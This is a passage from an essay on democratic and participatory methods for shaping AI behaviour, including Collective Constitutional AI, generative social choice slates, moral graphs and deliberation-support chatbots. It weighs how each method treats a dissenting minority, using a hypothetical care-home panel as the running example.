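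Many of the statements were also easy to accept. The final text includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", that is "most worthwhile", or that is "most acceptable". People with opposing values can all agree to these because each can decide what counts as good or acceptable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that the participants voted without deliberating.

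### What the public's constitution left out

The researchers had started the voting with 21 statements of their own, some chosen to represent different perspectives. One was that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and another was that it should protect free speech and avoid censorship even when faced with offensive content. Neither is among the 75 principles of the final constitution, presumably because each had too little support from at least one group. An American reader would associate these statements with opposite political camps, so the process seems to have treated the camps evenly by dropping a demand from each.

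Leaving out both sides' statements can still favour one side. On the care-home panel, none of the three statements would have reached 0.723, so a constitution made this way would contain nothing about care for parents. It would still contain a principle that the American participants adopted: "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy." A model trained to follow that principle will probably help the son choose freely. The majority would then get its way through a general principle, even though the records would show that both sides' specific statements had failed.

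People outside the consultation can also be worse off. Anthropic's own constitution included four principles against responses likely to seem harmful or offensive to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public constitution has no such principle, though it does include one that the model should accept people of all races and religions. Huang and colleagues warn that a sample of Americans cannot represent everyone whom language models affect. If the dissenting member came from one of those societies, Anthropic's constitution would have protected her more explicitly than the public one.

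After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They made few changes and settled disputes by agreement among themselves. But participants had voted only on the original statements, so anyone whose meaning the researchers changed had no chance to object.

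### How the trained model differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, asks the model to be accessible to disabled people.

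The models also handled disputed questions differently. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model declined to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model declined more often, and its answers matched the views of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

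A model that answers questions of fact but avoids questions of opinion has to decide which kind each question is. The dissenting member thinks there is a right answer to whether a son has a duty to his mother, while the majority considers it a matter of opinion. If the model declined to discuss the duty to stay objective, it would be following the majority's classification.

The experiment shows that the public can change a model's behaviour through a written text without making the model less capable. The evidence that the model followed what people wrote is weaker, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

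### OpenAI's consultations and their assumptions

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied the teams' reports and interviewed or wrote to members of six teams. They found that most of the projects were variations on Polis. They also found that OpenAI and most of the teams shared six assumptions: that participation must work at a large scale, concern a single general model, take the same form for everyone, produce abstract principles, end in consensus, and involve a representative sample.

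The assumption about principles is directly relevant to the care-home panel. The Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot question people until they reached the values beneath their political slogans, then arranged these values in a "moral graph". Moats and Ganguly doubt that such values can guide an assistant. They suggest that American Republicans and Democrats might both accept "The wisdom of elders is important", but it isn't clear what a model should do with this. The dissenting member and the majority could probably both accept it too, but that wouldn't settle how to answer the son.

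Another team, Case Law for AI, asked people to choose between possible replies in particular situations, such as a guest refusing to leave a flat, and varied details such as how long the guest had stayed. Organisers could vary the son's question in the same way, which would show the limits of the duty. A vote on principles hides those limits. But members would still disagree about some cases, and somebody would have to settle those cases.

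A third team, Recursive Public, thought too much emphasis on consensus could hide the range of opinion. It used language models to sort statements by theme and display them, and saw the result as a starting point for negotiation.

Moats and Ganguly conclude that small, marginal groups will stay marginal in exercises of this kind because larger groups outvote them or organisers presume to know their concerns. They illustrate the second danger with their focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They had expected the teachers to complain that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western. The teachers weren't very concerned about that, but one worried that students would learn to predict the questions if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes across the country.

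The focus group was small and informal, and Moats and Ganguly did not measure how consultations treat minorities. But arithmetic supports their point about size. A community that makes up 1% of the population will have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000. Polis sorts participants into at most five groups, and ten people are too few to stand out as one of them. Organisers who want to learn what such a community thinks have to approach it directly, as the Inclusive AI team did with disabled people in the United States and participants from the Global South.

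OpenAI dropped the assumption about principles in its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, where people ranked replies to particular prompts. But its headline figure of about 80% agreement does not separate disagreement with the Spec from disagreement among the participants. Agreement could reach 80% if all participants accepted the Spec's ranking on four prompts out of five, or if four fifths of them always accepted it and the other fifth always rejected it, as the 20 panel members might. A developer would need to respond quite differently in the second case.

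Like Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's consultation was not binding. Moats and Ganguly quote a speaker at a civic technology conference who said that such exercises are only "market research" if nothing is at stake. That is too dismissive, because both processes changed what a model does or were meant to. But participants in a non-binding process have no remedy if the company sets their values aside.

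### Returning several statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), one of the ten projects, uses a language model to produce a slate instead of a single text. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion. Each statement is meant to express a person's whole view of the subject, because Fish and colleagues expected statements about separate aspects of a view to be vague and inoffensive.

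They designed a guarantee for minorities called balanced justified representation. The software matches every person to one statement, with equal numbers for each statement, apart from rounding. For *n* people and *k* statements, a group has a valid complaint if three things are true:

- It contains at least *n*/*k* people.
- Some possible statement exists that every member would rate at or above a certain level.
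- Every member's assigned statement falls below that level in his or her own rating.

The slate satisfies the guarantee if no group has such a complaint. With five statements for 100 people, a group needs 20 members. Suppose all 20 dissenters would say that a statement of the duty captures their view "excellently". The software must then match at least one of them to a statement they rate at least as highly, so it cannot fill the slate with five versions of free choice.

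To build the slate, the software looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It matches those 20 to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements. Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies the guarantee if the language model can write the best statement for any group and predict everyone's ratings perfectly.

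The guarantee requires only that one of the dissenters be satisfied, so they may not get a statement of their own. Suppose one dissenter is also very happy with "The assistant should first ask what the mother wants", and the software matches him to it along with 19 members of the majority. After three more rounds, the other 19 dissenters and one member of the majority remain. The software scores each candidate for the final statement by the lowest rating any of these 20 people gives it. The one person who rejects the duty would give a plain statement of it a very low rating, so the software might choose "Consider family responsibilities" instead. The slate would then meet the guarantee but leave out the duty.

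The length of the slate also determines how large a minority must be to have a claim. With five statements, 19 dissenters are too few, but with ten statements, a group of ten is large enough. If the organisers want a single statement, the guarantee protects only all 100 people together.

### How well people recognised themselves

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Americans how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt that the slate of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". A later experiment, in August 2024, covered abortion, a more divisive subject. One sample of 100 Americans wrote at length about their views, which the software used to produce five statements. Three supported legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship.

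A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view. After the researchers had matched 20 people to each statement, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated the match below "well", the midpoint of the scale. Because people were judging descriptions of their own views, these results are better evidence against misrepresentation than outsiders' ratings or the distance between text embeddings. However, the people who had written the opinions never saw the statements, so the experiment shows only that others with similar views recognised themselves.

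The guarantee may explain only part of the success. When the researchers simply asked the language model GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 of the 100 people gave their match one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method did only slightly better.

Fish and colleagues also looked for groups who might have a complaint. The largest they found for their own slate had five members. All five said that a statement in favour of criminalising abortion in every case captured their view "exceptionally", and all had rated their assigned statement lower. A valid complaint needs 20 people, so the slate passed this check without having to include a view that these five people fully recognised as their own. However, the researchers could test the slate only against the five GPT-4o statements.

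Like the Habermas Machine, the software depends on predicted ratings. When tested on ratings it had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put 87% of pairs of ratings in the right order. To guard against errors, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and that organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a valid complaint. The dissenting member could then submit her own account of the duty, and participants' actual votes would show whether the slate had ignored it.

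In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the method to statements of different lengths and a limit on the length of the whole slate. They prove guarantees that hold even when the language model makes mistakes. They also explain why a slate should reflect how many people hold each view. If it gave one statement to each side of a dispute, readers might think opinion was evenly divided. A slate for the larger panel should therefore give about four fifths of its space to the majority and one fifth to the dissenters.

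### What a developer can do with a slate

A slate shows a developer what people think, but the assistant will give the son one answer. The developer could train the assistant to describe the views on the slate and let the son decide. The assistant would then at least state the duty that most of the dissenters accept, instead of saying "some people feel an obligation."

This works only while the assistant is giving advice. If the son asks it to fill in the form that reserves a place at a care home, the assistant can fill it in, refuse, or first ask whether he has talked to his mother. It cannot do all three, and the slate, however representative, doesn't determine which to choose.

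The developer could also use the slate to weight the training. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every Polis statement and using the better-supported ones more often in training. With the panel's slate, four fifths of the training signals would favour free choice and one fifth the duty. But proportions that make sense for a list of opinions are hard to apply to conduct. The model might learn to follow the majority nearly every time, or it might learn to raise the duty with one son in five, regardless of his circumstances. The dissenters asked for a rule that applies to every son, and neither outcome gives them that.

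A more defensible use of the slate keeps it separate from the decision. The developer, or the panel by a vote, chooses what the assistant will do and publishes the slate next to the rule, so anyone can see which views lost and how many people held them. Whoever makes the choice can then explain it to the dissenters in terms of what they believe. The dissenters have still lost, but they can cite the published slate when the developer revises the rule.

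For some questions, each statement on a slate could become a setting that users choose for themselves, which would avoid choosing one for everyone. For a matter of taste, such as how warm the assistant should sound, this is better than any collective decision. These settings would also be better than ones a developer invents, because people would have confirmed that the descriptions fit them. But settings don't help with a duty that is supposed to bind the son whatever he chooses. They also give no choice to his mother, whose care is at stake.

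Moats and Ganguly would go further and question why everyone should use one general model. They point to the Ubuntu project, which developed an image generator with African artists so that the artists could receive credit and payment when it drew on their work. Similarly, a congregation could commission an assistant that uses its members' language about duty. The members would have more control over its wording than any minority can have over ChatGPT's, but most sons would never use the congregation's assistant.

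A developer that offered many settings would still need common rules for what the assistant does when people never choose a setting, and for which settings it will refuse to offer. For example, a son might want a setting that helps him hide the sale of his mother's house from her. OpenAI's call for democratic inputs included how far an assistant should adapt to its users as an example question. People can answer that question differently, as they did in the experiment on chatbots, but a developer that applied each person's own answer to that person would no longer be setting a limit.

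## Tools that aim at understanding instead of agreement

Some software is meant to help people understand each other rather than to find a text they can share. These tools suggest how to phrase a reply to an opponent, question people about their views before they meet, or interview them about the values behind their opinions. Researchers need a way to measure understanding to find out whether such tools would help the members of the care-home panel, but each available measure can give a good score to a conversation in which people failed to understand each other.

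### How to measure understanding

The easiest method is to ask people. A survey can ask the four whether they understand the dissenting member's reasons, or ask her whether she feels understood. Both answers can be sincere and wrong, which was also a weakness of the participant surveys in the Habermas Machine experiments. Self-ratings can even fall as understanding improves. People tend to overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". One of the four might rate his understanding at 6 out of 7, then lower it to 4 when somebody asks whether the duty extends to a widowed daughter-in-law, even though he has just learned something from the question.

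A stricter test is to have each side restate the other's view and let the other side grade the restatement. But the person grading may be too lenient, perhaps because she is tired or grateful that somebody tried. A majority member could also repeat her sentences in a different order without being able to say how her view applies to a case she had not mentioned.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test in 2011, the ideological Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a human's. In Caplan's version, a person answers questions as if he held his opponents' view, and people who do hold it try to spot the impostor. On the larger panel, ten of the 80 majority members could answer questions about filial duty as if they were dissenters, and ten of the 20 dissenters could answer as themselves. The other ten dissenters would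 judge the anonymous answers. A majority member passes if the judges accept his answers as genuine about as often as they accept the real ones. To pass, he must work out what the duty implies in cases nobody has explained to him.

This test has weaknesses too. Judges may reward stock phrases and reject a real dissenter whose view is unusual. A participant could have a chatbot write his answers. One judge's verdicts are weak evidence, since someone guessing will get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. A good mimic can also pass without considering that the view might be true, which Gadamer thought a listener must do.

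Researchers can also score what people say to each other. The Discourse Quality Index, based on Habermas's discourse ethics, gives points for justifying claims, respecting other groups and their arguments, and trying to build consensus. The score doesn't depend on how well people think they understand each other. But it measures what the speaker contributes, so a well-argued message scores highly even if nobody understands it. A group that carefully explored an irreconcilable conflict without proposing a compromise would also lose points. Intersubjective consistency doesn't test understanding directly either.

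### Suggesting a better reply

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that helps people phrase their disagreement. In October 2022, 1,574 people in the United States discussed gun laws online in pairs, where one person wanted stricter laws and the other did not. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had help from the language model GPT-3. At every other turn, the software intercepted that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner could legitimately disagree, and the third was simply more polite. The sender could pick a rewording, edit it or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

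The assistant mainly benefited its user's conversation partner. Partners who received at least one message that the assistant had tried to improve rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in pairs without an assistant, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect and listen to opponents on gun policy in general was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats with all four interventions. People who used the assistant did not report a better conversation, but they also became more willing to listen to opponents. The assistant had no effect on either person's view of gun laws.

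Argyle and colleagues welcome that last result, because they wanted to improve conversations without steering people's opinions. It is also evidence that people can feel better understood without moving closer to agreement. But only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted the intended length, and the researchers found no remaining effects in a follow-up nearly three months later. Earlier research led by Bail, which the paper cites, showed that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

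The experiment measured whether people felt understood, and the assistant could make them feel that way even if their partner didn't understand them. The paper's example of an acknowledging phrase is "I can see you care a lot about this issue". On the care-home panel, the equivalent would be "I can see that family matters a lot to you", a kinder version of the description the dissenting member rejected. She might feel respected and still be misunderstood. The sender can also pass on GPT-3's restatement with a click, so the recipient's satisfaction doesn't show that the sender could have written it.

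The researchers checked whether the rewritten messages stayed on topic. They sorted messages by meaning into clusters such as background checks or school safety, and found the same mix of topics before and after rewriting. This rules out a large change of subject, but the check, like the embedding test of the Habermas Machine, could miss a duty reworded as a feeling.

### Questioning people before they meet

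A chatbot can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

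Everyone first read a short factual briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot about their view, some wrote about it alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Both the chatbot and the writing instructions covered what the participants thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the chatbot not to praise or criticise anyone's position or try to make it less extreme. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI.

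The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index and reported differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (*d* = 0.31), which means about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They also scored higher than the groups that had reflected in writing (*d* = 0.27). Preparation with the chatbot improved scores only in groups whose members disagreed at the outset.

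Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of the opposing side's reasons higher than people in the other two conditions did (*d* = 0.16 and 0.17). They also said they felt more empathy than those who had written alone (*d* = 0.15), but the paper reports no such gain over those who had watched the video. These effects are small. At *d* = 0.15, about 56% of the chatbot's users would score above the comparison group's average.

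After the discussion, the advantage in reported understanding was no longer statistically significant. The paper contains contradictory statements about empathy, one that the advantage there had also lost significance and another that it persisted compared with written reflection.

People who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video (*d* = 0.14). This fits a theory, discussed by Li and colleagues, that people who reason alone mostly collect arguments for what they already believe. The writers also rated their own understanding of the policy lower (*d* = −0.20). The researchers interpret this as the illusion of explanatory depth wearing off, so the lower ratings may have been an improvement.

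The researchers used the same language model as the chatbot and as the scorer of every message. The main result depends on those scores, which might favour the kind of reasoning the chatbot had just encouraged. The scores agreed closely with those from another Google model and with a human check of 108 messages, which makes a large bias unlikely. The index also averages over messages, so a group that puts its argument into one long message can score higher than a group that spreads the same argument over several short ones.

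Opinions changed as well, though the chatbot mostly affected when they changed:

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change over the whole session, in points out of 7 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during the discussion, in points | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

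The total change was about the same in all three conditions, which offers some reassurance that the chatbot did not push people in a particular direction. The last row suggests that better preparation may bring people closer together, but the researchers report only whether each figure differs from zero, not whether the figures differ from each other. If the pattern is real, a tool for understanding can also produce agreement, and an organiser who used one would have to check that the dissenting member had not simply given way.

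### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, explain how the Meaning Alignment Institute's moral graph works. Following Taylor, they treat a value as something a person looks for when choosing because it is part of living well, and not only as a means to something else. When a man chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, looking for one that is open is merely practical, but looking for one quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value.

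Participants start with a question that a user might ask an assistant. For example, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Participants tell a chatbot what the assistant should take into account. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, or about a time when they acted on it. The chatbot then writes a values card, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things that someone with this value pays attention to. Participants can edit the card until they are satisfied.

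Next, GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Other participants say whether the person became wiser. The second value counts as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the first, or balances it with something else, so that the person no longer needs the first. If a majority agrees, an arrow runs from the first value to the second. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

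The winning values come from PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. It ranks values by how much time a traveller would spend at each one if they usually followed an arrow to the next value but sometimes jumped to one at random. Suppose the larger panel's graph has an arrow from "Caring for my mother myself" to "Sharing the care", and another from there to "Letting each person choose". If the traveller follows the arrows 85% of the time, and always jumps from a value with no outgoing arrow, they spend about 18%, 34% and 47% of their time at the three values, in that order. The last two values have one incoming arrow each, but "Letting each person choose" ranks first because its arrow comes from a value that also has an incoming arrow.

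This lets a value win even if few people proposed it. In the trial, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that appeared most often in interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can discover expertise without anyone choosing the experts.

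But the dissenting member might accept the first arrow in the panel's graph, because siblings can share the duty, and reject the second. The graph would still rank free choice above care by the son, even though nobody had compared the two directly. The researchers acknowledge assuming that judgments of wisdom can form chains like this, and their data support the assumption for at least one step.

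The trial involved 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Of these, 97% arrived at a values card, and the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants. The researchers also present an 89% figure as approval of the whole graph, but each participant saw only their own value and two neighbouring ones, and judged whether their own was in a fair position.

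The interview aims at understanding and gives the person who holds a value the final say over its description, but its format still causes a problem for the dissenting member. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately separate values from norms, so if she says that a son owes his mother care, the chatbot should ask what good this rule protects. She might approve a card about noticing when a mother needs her child and not just a helper. The card would describe something she cares about but leave out her claim that the son is not free to refuse. The paper makes a similar shift when it pairs the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with the aim of helping someone find people with "more wisdom and life experience". A believer who thinks the leader's word is binding would hardly accept that as the same view.

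The judgments about wisdom aim at a new consensus, because a majority decides which value is wiser. Losing this vote could be worse than losing an ordinary one. On the larger panel, for example, a story might describe a man who once thought he had to nurse his mother himself and then learned to respect everyone's choices. If most of the 80 said he had become wiser, the graph would show the dissenters' view as a stage that people outgrow. GPT-4 would also have written the story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this could sway participants and that nobody yet knows how much.

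They answer the charge of forced agreement by arguing that many conflicts between values are illusory. People may express the same value in different slogans, or hold different values that each suit different contexts. This is often true, and an interview is a good way to find out. They left two values unranked when they could not reconcile them, which happened in about 4% of cases. But the format removes some conflicts before anyone can count them, because the graph never records a dispute about whether a duty exists as a dispute about a duty.

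### A party that collects disagreement

Team Mirai, a small Japanese party led by the software engineer Takahiro Anno, used chatbots to collect voters' views without trying to reconcile them. Before the election of February 2026, its software explained the party's proposals and asked voters what they wanted. The party received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Asia Times describes another of its tools, an open-source platform called Idobata, where citizens discuss issues with chatbots that report back to the party.

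The main election issue was the cost of living, and the major parties promised to cut the consumption tax. A significant minority of voters doubted that a cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. After reviewing dozens of suggestions, Team Mirai proposed keeping the tax at its existing level and instead introducing a child tax credit and lowering social insurance contributions. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) reports that the party won 11 seats in the lower house, where it previously had none.

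A system that selected the statements with the broadest support would probably have passed over the doubters. Team Mirai could represent them in parliament with almost 7% of the vote because Japan fills some seats in proportion to votes. The party also had to defend its choice in public, and voters could reject it. These reports don't show that the chatbots caused the party's success, since its plans for new technology also attracted voters.

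The 20 dissenters on the larger panel have no such route. A developer that writes one rule for an assistant has no parliament where a fifth of the public gets a fifth of the seats. The developer could still copy part of the arrangement by collecting objections without merging them and naming the people who decide, but users could not vote those people out.

Team Mirai's tools also helped the party understand voters more than they helped voters understand each other. Wichers reports that the published code contained a list of blocked terms, and that the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude, which has its own limits. It isn't clear whether the party knew about the specific restrictions. She also describes a study of the same election in which Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall asked five major chatbots for voting advice on behalf of simulated voters. The chatbots consistently recommended the Communist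 Party to left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions. The chatbots could read the Communist Party's newspaper freely, while most major news outlets had blocked them.

### Whether a mediator needs a horizon

For Gadamer, people understand each other from within their own horizons, and a language model arguably has no horizon. Razeghi reports that Pinell draws on Gadamer to argue that such models have not acquired natural language, because they lack genuine understanding, a historical tradition, a community to talk with and a world that their words are about.

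*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* uses Habermas's theory to reach a similar conclusion. People revise their values together by questioning each other's descriptions of what they need. When someone revises her values after talking to a chatbot, only she has reconsidered anything, because the chatbot cannot question its developer's rules, such as a ban on certain words.

Kommers and colleagues reply that generative systems are "context machines", which relate each word to the words around it. As a model processes a passage, it repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word in light of the whole. They compare this with the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader's understanding of a sentence changes with her understanding of the book, and vice versa. The comparison makes it plausible that a model can pick up what the dissenting member means by "owes", but it does not show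 that she could change how the model sees its own assumptions.

Razeghi avoids the dispute by treating whatever a model writes as a candidate reading, which people must accept, correct or reject. He wants systems to show several labelled readings together, each with its sources and assumptions. From the dissenting member's testimony, a model could produce both "She feels strongly bound to her parents" and "She believes that every child is bound to his or her parents", with the sentences that support each, and she could choose the second.

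This is the better answer for a panel. Pinell may be right that a model cannot be a partner in understanding, but it could still help people understand each other, as a dictionary does without having a horizon. The practical danger is that readers treat a fluent text as settled, as Razeghi himself warns. If the four see only the first reading, they may have no reason to look for another.

### Whose words people use

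A chatbot may also narrow the language people use to describe their values. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* argues that chatbots gradually reshape people's access to the words they need to examine their own wants. It draws on Taylor's view that people judge their desires in terms they learn from their community, such as "noble" and "base". The son may have grown up with words such as "honour" and "ingratitude". If every assistant he consults uses words such as "boundaries", "options" and "self-care" instead, he may find it harder to ask whether he is behaving badly towards his mother, even though he is still free to choose.

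The tools themselves show signs of this. The opinions that agents wrote on the HABERMOLT platform tended to sound alike, and so do the sample cards in the moral graph paper. One card, "Embodied Authenticity", describes noticing bodily sensations that show whether a speaker fully endorses what she is saying. Another lists "openings" that a speaker can create for a conversation partner. This vocabulary suits someone who wants to live authentically, but it has few words for what people owe each other.

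These examples show uniform language. To show a lasting change in how people think, researchers would have to follow users over time. Defenders of the tools can also point out that some people start with too few words to describe what they value. Participants in the moral graph trial said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. A woman who has never had to explain why she nursed her father may welcome a patient interviewer. Human facilitators also have favourite terms, and a panel dominated by one culture will impose its vocabulary even without software.

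However, a popular model could introduce the same phrases into thousands of consultations, while a facilitator's habits affect only one room. Organisers can limit the damage by printing the dissenting member's own words beside any machine-written version. Tools that ask questions are also safer than tools that supply answers. Even so, the chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment could suggest an opposing consideration, which would be in the chatbot's wording.

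### What a restatement leaves out

If a machine restates the dissenting member's view and she approves every word, the other four can read it in a minute, which spares her much of the explaining. The approved restatement may also be more accurate than what they would remember from an afternoon's talk.

Reading the text still differs from the conversation Gadamer described, in which each partner lets the other's claim count against his own view. The machine cannot do this for the four. They might do it themselves while reading, as people do with books, but they can also skim the text and move on. If one of them objects that a son's own children need him too, the text cannot answer. The machine could answer for the dissenting member, but it may invent a reply that she would reject, and she may never find out.

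Li and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain in understanding comes from talking to people. Seven minutes with a chatbot raised people's reported understanding of their opponents, but those who had watched a video instead largely caught up after ten minutes of discussion. The researchers suggest that the chatbot had given its users some of the benefits of a discussion in advance. During the real discussion, an opponent in the group could correct anything they had imagined wrongly. Without that discussion, a majority member might invent a dissenting member's reasons with a chatbot and go home convinced that he understood her.

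People also seem to want to meet each other. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes an online deliberation about adult social care with 41 residents of Camden in London. For part of it, they talked in small groups by audio only, without a facilitator, while software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas in these sessions. But several said they would have preferred to see each other, and one reported that two nervous participants "hardly said a word". A written interview with a chatbot might have suited those two better, at least as a start.

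Researchers could test how far a machine's restatement of a dissenting member's view can replace talking to her. Some panels would read a restatement she had approved, others would talk to her, and a third set would do both. A week later, every majority member would answer questions about new cases as she would, without help, and people who share her view would judge the answers. If those who only read the restatement did as well as those who had talked to her, organisers could spare minorities much of the explaining. The answers would not show whether the readers had considered that she might be right, so researchers should also ask what each of them now found harder to defend in his own view.
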